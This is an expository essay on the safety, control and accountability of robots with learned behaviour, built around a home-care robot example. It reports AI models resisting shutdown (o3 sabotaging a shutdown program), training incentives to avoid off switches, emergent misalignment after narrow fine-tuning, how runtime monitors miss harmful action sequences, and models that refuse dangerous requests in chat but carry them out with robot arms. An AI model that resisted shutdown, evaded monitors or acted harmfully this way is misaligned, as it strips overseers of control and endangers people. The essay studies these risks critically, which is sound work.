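A more alarming side effect is that training a language model on one narrow task can make it behave harmfully in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. They expected it to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also began to recommend violence and claim that AI should enslave humans, in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, compared with none before the training. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

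Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalised from the apparent intention behind the code. They caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

A later paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict much of this unevenness before the harmful training began. They measured how far the original model's internal activity on a test question was from its average activity on the training data. Questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after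 training, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The harm scores were averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so single answers are probably harder to predict.

Li and colleagues also asked models to play an evil character and found no such pattern. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the switch to an evil personality that some earlier researchers had proposed. If they are right, a robot's makers should look for side effects first in situations that resemble the new training data. But the method requires access to the model's internal activity and a list of situations to test.

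The damage is harder to reverse than to detect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence (2026)*, training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Steering the model towards honesty by altering its internal activity reduced this to 21 to 24 per cent, depending on the method.

The result closest to robotics comes from a model that answers questions about pictures. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma3-4B, on racist answers about photographs of faces. They then asked it about unrelated pictures and had another model score the answers for harm from 0 to 100. The average score rose from about 1 to 71. On questions without pictures, the average reached only 41, so a text-only test would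 have underestimated the damage. The scores are on the high side because they count only the worst of three answers to each question. Further training on harmless examples reduced the behaviour but did not remove it completely.

It is unclear how much bad data this takes. Betley and colleagues cite work in which at least 75 per cent of the programming examples had to be insecure. Gulati and Raval report a score of 39 when only 10 per cent of their examples were harmful. However, they give the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, so one figure may be a copying mistake.

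None of these studies measured a robot's movements, and no published experiment seems to have shown emergent misalignment in a robot. It could occur, since engineers often build robot policies from the kind of model Gulati and Raval tested, and the hurried nurses' records are a narrow set of bad examples. But training on movements might weaken the effect, or confine it to what the robot says.

### Correcting a robot without retraining it

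People can sometimes correct a robot with words, without changing its weights. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), researchers added a one-sentence correction to the instruction for the robot model π0.5. In a simulated task of putting a black bowl in a drawer, this fixed nine of ten failures. The correction worked best when the robot failed in a similar way each time. A real robot asked to fold a shirt or stack boxes failed in all 30 trials, with or without the correction, because it could complete at most one step of the task.

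A correction written as a sentence has no side effects on other tasks, and a nurse could write one herself. But it works only if the policy responds to the wording, and π0.5 often carried out a task it had been told not to do. A hospital would therefore have to test a prohibition before relying on it.

### Faults that prevent a stop

During a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in 2026, a humanoid robot lost its remote connection, fell on its back and made movements that looked like seizures. According to a column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, technicians had to pin it down to switch it off. Nothing in the column suggests that the robot had learned to resist, and a robot whose rules were all written by people could have failed in the same way.

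For such failures, the columnist Mala Bhargava wants an emergency stop in the hardware that cuts power to the motors. It should work without Wi-Fi and regardless of what the robot's software does. This is good advice for robots that learn their rules too, since no policy can move a motor that has no power. But someone has to be close enough to reach the switch, and a heavy humanoid that loses power may fall on the person next to it. Some machines also act too quickly for a human supervisor to step in, as Vallor and Bekey warn about self-driving cars.

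### Why training can favour avoiding the switch

Learning adds a separate problem, because a robot trained towards a goal may score better if nobody switches it off. Suppose the home-care robot works in a care home and learns by reinforcement, earning one point for each dose it delivers on a round of 20. If it goes past the nurses' station, a nurse switches it off in one round out of five before it delivers anything, so it averages 16 points. A detour that avoids the nurses leaves time for only 19 doses, but that still scores more than 16, so training will favour the detour. This can happen even if the robot has no fear of being switched off and no representation of the switch.

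Whether a robot learns such a detour also depends on the learning method, as Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Some methods judge an action by what happened next, including any interruption, so they can teach a robot to avoid people who interrupt it. Q-learning, which keeps the estimates Q(s, a) described earlier, judges an action by assuming the robot will take the best available action at every later step, so an interruption does not count against the action that preceded it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, with enough exploration, Q-learning eventually learns the same policy as it would have without interruptions. They also showed how to modify one of the other methods to fix this problem.

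A policy trained only to copy nurses has no score to protect and so no such incentive. But some robots use a language model as a planner, and language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told OpenAI's model o3 to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, it instead sabotaged the shutdown program by changing files on a computer. A robot's planner could do the same only if it had access to the program that stops the robot, which is another reason to put the switch in the hardware.

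### The off-switch game

A robot could also be designed to benefit from leaving its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes how. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait for the person to decide. The person knows U and lets the robot act only if U is positive.

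Suppose the robot is deciding whether to remind a patient again about his medicine. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the reminder is worth 10 to him and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a nurse allows the reminder when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. In general, if U is the value of the action to the patient, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off. The robot gains by waiting whenever it estimates that U could be either positive or negative.

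The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the nurse makes the wrong decision in a fraction q of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 10q, which is more than 4 only if q is below 0.3. In this example, the robot should therefore wait only if the nurse is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the reminder is good, the nurse's error rate has to be below 1 per cent. If the robot is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting, even if the nurse is never wrong.

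A robot has the least reason to let people stop it when it is confident and wrong, which is when they most need to stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes a related criticism, showing that a robot may stop deferring to people if its makers have made a mistake in its model of what people value. The game also assumes that waiting has no drawbacks and that the robot chooses its actions by estimating their value to people. A typical policy learned by imitation makes no such estimate, so the result does not apply to it. The result suggests how engineers could build a robot that accepts being switched off, but it does not show that robots built in other ways would accept it.

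### Who answers for the robot?

Vallor and Bekey ask who should be held responsible if a robot makes a catastrophic error that no programmer introduced or could have specifically predicted, and that people could have prevented only by keeping the robot out of society. Andreas Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
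2. If a machine learns in use, its behaviour depends partly on experiences that its makers did not choose.
3. So neither its makers nor its users can sufficiently foresee or control some of its acts.
4. So nobody is responsible for those acts.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, which existing ideas of responsibility cannot close. His second premise describes a robot that keeps learning while in use. If the makers instead freeze the policy before sale, they have chosen all its training data and can test exactly what they sell. They may still fail to foresee what the robot does in a new situation, but they cannot blame anything it learned after sale.

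The first premise is the weakest, because it does not specify what a person must foresee. A dog's owner can be responsible for letting it run loose without knowing whom it will bite or when. Suppose a company has 5,000 home-care robots that each handle one refusal a day and get one in a thousand wrong. The company can't say which patients its robots will fail tomorrow, but it should expect about five. It deployed the robots knowing this, so it can be held responsible for that choice. Vallor and Bekey reach a similar conclusion, arguing that humans are "always morally accountable" for the effects of these machines because people deliberately design them.

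This reply covers most of the harm a robot is likely to do, but not harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, because knowing the error rate would not have helped. People may also want more than compensation. The law can make a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, but a patient's daughter may want to know who did wrong. In 2016, John Danaher called the lack of anyone who deserves punishment a "retribution gap".

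### Two conditions for meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for a form of control meant to prevent such gaps without requiring a person to supervise every act. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

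The home-care robot would fail the tracking condition if it kept offering a drug after a doctor had cancelled it, because its behaviour would not have changed when the reason for it disappeared. The makers can test for this without reading the weights by changing the reason and observing the robot, but only for reasons they think of. The robot would fail the tracing condition if the engineers knew how often it failed but left all decisions about patients to the hospital, while the hospital assumed the robot was safe. Each would understand only part of what the condition requires one person to understand.

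Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, argues that people should keep a learning system within limits they set in advance, and should know its training data, expected inputs and possible outputs. He also argues that such a system should not make value judgements that could cause harm, because those judgements require reasons it cannot give. He adds that people do not need machine learning to decide a case if they can list the reasons that should decide it.

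On this view, the robot may bring the tablets but should not decide whether to respect a refusal. This would close much of the gap, because a nurse would make the decision and could answer for it. But in practice it is hard to keep the robot out of the decision. If the robot reports that a patient is lucid, and the nurse accepts every refusal from lucid patients, the robot has in effect made the decision.

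### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The design made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

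The Board did not attribute the crash to anything the car had learned. People had designed the software this way, and they could easily have foreseen that someone would cross a road away from a crosswalk. The case therefore does not show the kind of gap Matthias described. The car failed the tracking condition because its software did not respond to the reason for braking, which applied wherever Herzberg crossed.

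The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

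## Do written rules, or rules combined with learning, avoid these dangers?

The Tempe crash shows that human-written rules can fail too. The gap in the Uber car's design was easier to find than a fault in a network's weights would be, but someone still had to think to look for it.

Suppose the makers of the home-care robot set aside their 1,000 records and write three rules instead:

1. Accept a refusal if the patient is clear-headed.
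2. Call a nurse if missing the drug could cause serious harm.
3. Call a nurse if the patient is distressed.

When a clear-headed patient refuses a heart drug, the first two rules require opposite things. The makers can rank the rules, but any ranking has a drawback. If rule 2 always takes priority, the patient can never refuse an important drug in private. If rule 1 does, the robot tells nobody that the patient has stopped taking the drug that keeps him alive. With 20 rules, there are 190 pairs to check for conflicts. Even a short ranked list can go wrong, as in Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), where a robot circles a dangerous pool because its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself cancel out.

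Rule 2 is also vague. A nurse can judge whether a sleepless night counts as serious harm, but someone has to give the robot a list of drugs or a probability. The makers then choose a number, as they did when they set the rewards for reinforcement learning, though this one would at least be written where a hospital could see it and object.

*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* distinguishes two reasons why some philosophers doubt that better-drafted rules would help. The first is Jonathan Dancy's view that no general principle can capture how morally relevant facts interact. A patient's pain, for example, is usually a reason to call a nurse. But if he has refused a painkiller to stay awake for his son's visit, he has already taken the pain into account, and a call would only spoil the visit. The second, practical reason is that a correct principle may still be impossible to run on a computer,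 since even "maximise well-being" requires the probability and value of every outcome of every option.

### A clear rule and a mistaken camera

To apply rule 3, the robot needs a trained network to tell from the camera image whether a patient is distressed, even though the rule itself seems clear. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients who refuse are distressed, and the network detects 90 of them but also classifies 45 of the 900 calm patients as distressed. The robot then applies rule 3 correctly to the network's output all 1,000 times, but still responds wrongly to 55 patients.

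The mistakes may also be unfair, because Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive. If 20 of the distressed patients have the disease and the network detects distress in only 12 of them, patients with Parkinson's make up eight of the ten it misses. An auditor who read the rule would find nothing wrong, since it does not mention the disease, and could not learn from it why the network missed those eight. So the network that interprets the camera images can still introduce bias and opacity, and the staff cannot correct either by rewriting the rule.

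### How easily can someone corrupt an ethical robot?

Written rules also make a robot easier to alter for bad purposes. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield describe a small humanoid robot that helped a player in a simple game by predicting the results of its possible actions and scoring them by how good they were for the player. With small changes to the program, the same robot competed with the player or behaved aggressively towards him.

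A robot that can prevent harm must be able to predict it, so anyone who can change how the robot scores outcomes can make it seek harm instead. In the home-care robot, it might be enough to change the score for a harmful missed dose from −20 to +20. Vanderelst and Winfield still favour ethical robots, but conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that laws must do so.

This is a good argument for protecting the software, but not for preferring learned behaviour. Corrupting a learned policy requires retraining it, and the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this can be easy too. A hospital could detect a changed score by comparing the program with an approved copy and reading the line that differs. If the weights of a learned policy were altered, the same comparison would show that something had changed but not what the change would do.

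Defenders of top-down design reply to these objections that they would use written rules only where people largely agree on the answer, and leave hard cases to human beings. In easy cases a machine doesn't need the wisdom of an experienced doctor, so it hardly matters that it follows its principles like a technical manual. Where principles conflict, designers can weight them using their considered judgement, as people do in ordinary life.

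On this view, the home-care robot would accept a clear-headed patient's refusal of a vitamin and call a nurse about everything else. A cautious hospital could reasonably choose this, and its patients would know what to expect. But the calls would take up nurses' time. If only 300 of 1,000 refusals are easy, the nurses get 700 calls. The robot would also still have to recognise who is clear-headed.

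### Written principles with learned numbers

*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* proposes a design in which people write the moral principles and a trained network estimates the quantities those principles require, such as the probability of harm. Since philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, the design includes several. A selection rule activates a principle only if all the information it needs is available or easy to obtain.

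Suppose a clear-headed patient refuses a drug, and the robot must either call a nurse or leave. It knows that a missed dose could kill him but not how likely that is, so it cannot calculate an expected value. It can still use the maximin principle, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leaving could result in a death, while calling would at worst annoy the patient, so it calls. The next day it gains access to his medical file and estimates the risk at 1 per cent. It can now maximise expected value. If a harmful missed dose counts as a loss of 20 points and a needless call as a loss of 1, leaving loses 0.2 points on average and calling loses 0.99, so the robot leaves.

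The patient's condition and wishes were the same on both days. The robot changed its answer partly because it had more data, which is sensible, and partly because the data activated a different moral principle, which is harder to defend. The amount of information does not show which principle is right. By the paper's own account, the design can activate a principle with disastrous results, or two principles that conflict. Its defence is that a machine with a single theory runs the same risks, and that complicated calculations of expected value will seldom be possible in practice.

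The design does reduce opacity. After a bad decision, the patient's daughter could learn which principle the robot used and what values it put in, and a nurse could see that the estimate of 1 per cent was absurd. But nobody could explain how the network arrived at that figure, and if the network learned from the hurried nurses' records, the estimate would reflect their bias. According to the paper, better estimates justify this remaining opacity. That is easier to accept for an estimate of how often a missed dose does harm, which people can later check against events, than for an estimate of how much a patient values his independence.

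### A learned policy under a monitor

Another hybrid leaves the policy's learning unrestricted and checks its output with a runtime monitor, a separate program between the policy and the motors. The monitor predicts where each planned movement will take the arm and, if the movement would break a written limit, replaces it with a safe one, usually a stop.

A program that checks robots against written safety rules would find many violations. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark that checks simulated robots against written rules about what must never happen during a task, or must happen first. Policies that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. In simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

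Monitors work best for limits on things that sensors can measure. Suppose the robot, moving at 0.5 metres per second, needs 0.3 seconds to react and another 0.2 seconds to brake. Safety standards commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so a patient walking towards the robot covers 0.8 metres in that half second. The robot covers 0.15 metres before it brakes and 0.05 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore trigger a stop when the patient is a metre away, plus a margin for measurement error. Engineers can check this calculation without knowing anything about the policy.

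Other dangers depend on what things mean, and a distance sensor cannot recognise that a patient is reaching for the wrong tablets. *LEASH* (2026) describes a monitor for such dangers in robots driven by large general-purpose models. Its three gates review the task, each action and each irreversible step, using current camera images as well as text. A general decision model makes the judgement, so one learned system is supervising another. If the policy and the monitor each overlook 10 per cent of distressed patients, together they overlook 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if both rely on the same network.

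The monitor's speed is also a problem. If it took four seconds to reason, as Tang and colleagues' robot model did, it would have to order the stop when the patient was almost nine metres away, a distance longer than most rooms.

A monitor that checks one step at a time can also miss a dangerous sequence. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes attacks that combine individually harmless actions to cause harm, and that language filters do not catch. The same could happen by accident if a robot brings a patient painkillers over the course of a day. Each one may be fine on its own, but together they could amount to an overdose unless the monitor counts the doses.

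Monitors mainly help people keep control, since they limit the damage a policy can do even if nobody understands it. They do not make the policy easier to understand, and they reduce bias only where someone has written a limit that the biased behaviour would break. Limits on speed and distance, for example, would not stop a robot from accepting too many refusals from group B. Stopping the robot can also be unsafe if it is carrying a drug the patient needs.

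### Proving what the robot will decide

Testing shows how a program behaves in some cases, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to prove what the program will do in every case its description covers. In model checking, a common method, a computer checks every state the program can reach for violations of a stated requirement.

The three rules at the start of this section depend on three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight kinds of patient. A checker would find that the rules conflict for three of them: the clear-headed patients who are distressed, at risk of serious harm, or both. No rule covers a fourth kind, the calm, confused patient who refuses a vitamin. The rules looked reasonable, but they fail in half the cases. A computer can do the same search for longer lists of rules, and for rules about what must happen after two missed doses, where a person would lose track.

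In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied formal verification to a program that chooses among plans, each marked with the ethical principles it would break. They verified that the program chooses a plan that breaks a principle only if every other available plan breaks one at least as serious.

Such a proof can establish that the robot calls a nurse whenever it believes that a patient is confused, but not that it calls one whenever a patient is confused. Researchers can also prove properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did so for networks with 300 hidden units, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Later tools handle larger networks, but for networks that interpret camera images the main obstacle is defining what to prove. To prove that a network recognises confusion, someone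 would first have to define a confused face in terms of pixels, and with such a definition the makers would not need the network.

Verification therefore suits designs that separate decision-making from perception, such as those that use written principles with numerical values learned from data. A vision-language-action model has no separate decision-making step to verify.

### Who sets the dial?

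Some writers would let people adjust a robot's ethics. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor imagine a self-driving car whose passengers choose how much weight it gives to their own lives and to other people's. The home-care robot could have a dial that sets the risk at which it calls a nurse, from 5 to 17 per cent. A patient who hates being fussed over could choose 17 per cent while he is well, and the robot would still follow that choice if he later became confused.

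The dial shows the value judgement that was hidden in the rewards, and people can change it without retraining anything. It also helps to establish who is responsible, because somebody chose the setting. But it is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of risk. If the robot underestimates the risk to patients in group B by half, a setting of 17 per cent is in effect 34 per cent for them.

People also have to decide who may change the setting. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that self-driving cars should all have the same compulsory setting, since drivers who each protect themselves could leave everyone less safe. The case for a personal setting is stronger here, because refusing a tablet mostly affects the person who refuses it. It is weaker if 50 patients share one nurse and all choose 5 per cent, since their choices then affect one another. Vanderelst and Winfield see adjustable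 ethics as another way for someone to turn a robot against people. For example, a relative who is tired of the robot's phone calls might well try to change the patient's setting.

### Constitutions for robots

In 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws partly because nobody knew how to program rules written in English into a robot. Language models have removed that obstacle. Engineers can now put a list of rules in ordinary language, called a constitution, at the start of a model's input and have it check whether a proposed action breaks them.

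Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark measures how well this works. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built it partly from American hospital reports of injuries and partly from photographs taken by robots and people in homes and offices. For each photograph, a model proposed a danger to add, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of the items.

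They used the same process to write constitutions. For each dangerous scene, the model also wrote a rule that would prevent the harm, and a program merged the rules, leaving out those that overlapped or conflicted. To amend a rule, the model invented a situation in which the rule gave the wrong answer and added an exception, repeating this up to ten times. The result is an unusual hybrid because the rules come from data but people can read and edit them.

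The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply 339 constitutions and scored each by how often the model's verdicts agreed with people's. In a second test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal test | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
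| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Short "good person" text, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3 per cent that Sermanet and colleagues highlight is the average of the two tests. For a model that nobody has tampered with, the winning constitution improved agreement by only about four points. This may overstate the benefit, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question (whether the instruction was undesirable) and because the researchers picked the winner from 339 candidates using the same questions. Amendments did not always help, and ten of them made Asimov's laws perform worse.

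The gain in the reversed test is much larger. Judging whether an action breaks the rule "do not leave the fenced area" depends less on a model's sense of good and bad than judging whether a good person would do it. However, the researchers had told the corrupted model to keep obeying its constitution, and a real attacker would be unlikely to add that instruction. They suggest running the check on a separate, protected system, but they did not build such a system into a robot.

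The winning constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words. A hospital's ethics committee could read it in an afternoon or two, but could hardly keep it all in mind. People can see which rules the robot has, but not how the model will interpret them. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. A model with a biased idea of who looks threatening could apply a fair rule just as badly. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution is complete and that interpreting one requires a model with common sense.

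### The later ASIMOV tests

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, presented a successor, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images that test whether a model stays within a robot's physical limits. For example, the model is told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms, and then has to point to the objects the robot may pick up.

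In the written scenarios, the best models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. They were less accurate, at no more than 74 per cent, in judging how an action would affect the danger. On video, GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks fell by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. In 56 per cent of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury was accurate to within half a second. The models broke the stated physical limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

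These results are a year old, and training reduced the last weakness. After learning from only 200 examples, a robotics model that wrote out its reasoning about each object broke the limits less often than any of the other models. Still, a written limit gives little protection if a model breaks it in more than a third of cases.

The next version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing control of a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks beyond its limits, orders a stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keeps tasks it is unsure about away from the model that moves the robot, and asks people for help when an instruction is unclear. The last behaviour matters most for the home-care robot, since calling a nurse is a request for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the benchmark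 along with new models, one of which DeepMind itself rates as its safest robotics model to date at following safety constraints.

### Judging a scene and acting in it

A model that correctly condemns a dangerous act when it is described may still perform it. Sun, Leet and colleagues tested this in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) with seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Their five dangerous requests included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a lithium power bank in a pot of water, and ammonia and bleach in the same cup.

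When a user asked in text how to do these things, the models refused 73 per cent of the time. When the same models saw camera images and directed the gripper of a simulated two-armed robot, they refused 19 per cent of the time. Six of the models also directed the gripper of a real robot, and refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. When three of those six controlled the real robot's joints directly, they refused in 41 per cent of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

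Missing information does not explain the difference. When the researchers described the objects and asked for a plan in text, the models refused in 68 of 70 cases to put the power bank in water. When the models had the same list and controlled the simulated gripper, they never refused. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 gripper trials, and tried to mix them in 18 of those 21.

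The study used only five tasks, each with one wording, and a language model labelled the simulated trials. Sun and colleagues also did not test whether a written constitution would have helped. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it appeared in every model. A high score on written scenarios is therefore weak evidence of what a robot will do. A home-care robot might answer every question about consent correctly and still leave the room when it should not.

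Researchers have begun to build tests that are closer to real action. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no judgements and tests of rule following do not adequately show whether a model makes safe decisions, and they include 540 longer tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) compares many benchmarks but lists none that times a robot's whole response to a danger on real hardware. It also finds none that measures whether real robots do what users want over repeated sessions.

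### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 20 January 2027, has special provisions for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year. The machine must also be able to tell its operators, in terms they understand, what it is going to do and why. The evidence on robots' written reasoning suggests that machines can produce plausible explanations much more easily than true ones.

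If a learned component performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot can stop, an independent body has to assess it before sale. But this duty applies only to components with self-evolving behaviour, which the Regulation does not define. A robot that keeps learning in patients' homes clearly qualifies, but a manufacturer might argue that a frozen policy no longer evolves. A learned policy may also escape independent assessment if a conventional monitor handles all the safety functions, even if the policy decides whose refusals the robot accepts.

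The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on "high-risk" systems. A home-care robot could qualify if its makers intend it to guide treatment, because it would then probably count as a medical device that needs independent assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. For a separate list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

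The duties closely match the objections to learned behaviour. Developers must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias. They must make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output, but they need not make its weights readable. People must be able to oversee the robot and stop it. If a system continues to learn, its developers must reduce the risk that biased output will distort its later training, as happened with the home-care robot's own log. They need no new assessment for changes they specified in advance and that the first assessment covered.

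The Act does not forbid learned rules of behaviour or require written ones. How strict it is in practice will depend on what assessors accept as "sufficiently" representative or transparent, and they will have few cases to go by before 2028.

### What safety standards require

Robot safety standards are older and more precise, but they mostly concern physical hazards. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, gives limits for the force and pressure a robot may apply to a person working beside it. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. A robot could meet the physical limits in all three and still leave a patient who needs a nurse.

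The standards also require a reliability that engineers can seldom demonstrate for learned components. Jindal and colleagues name ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by how rarely they fail, as a goal for AI systems. Its level d, common for robots' protective stops, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would mean running a robot for about three million hours, or 342 years, without such a failure. A fleet of 5,000 robots could do it in 25 days, but the count would start again after any retraining. Engineers can calculate failure rates for ordinary hardware from the known reliability of its parts, but they have no comparable method for calculating the chance that a network will overlook a person.

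Developers do not claim to have met this standard. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but cautions that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes its latest reasoning model for robots, and its terms forbid customers to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare.
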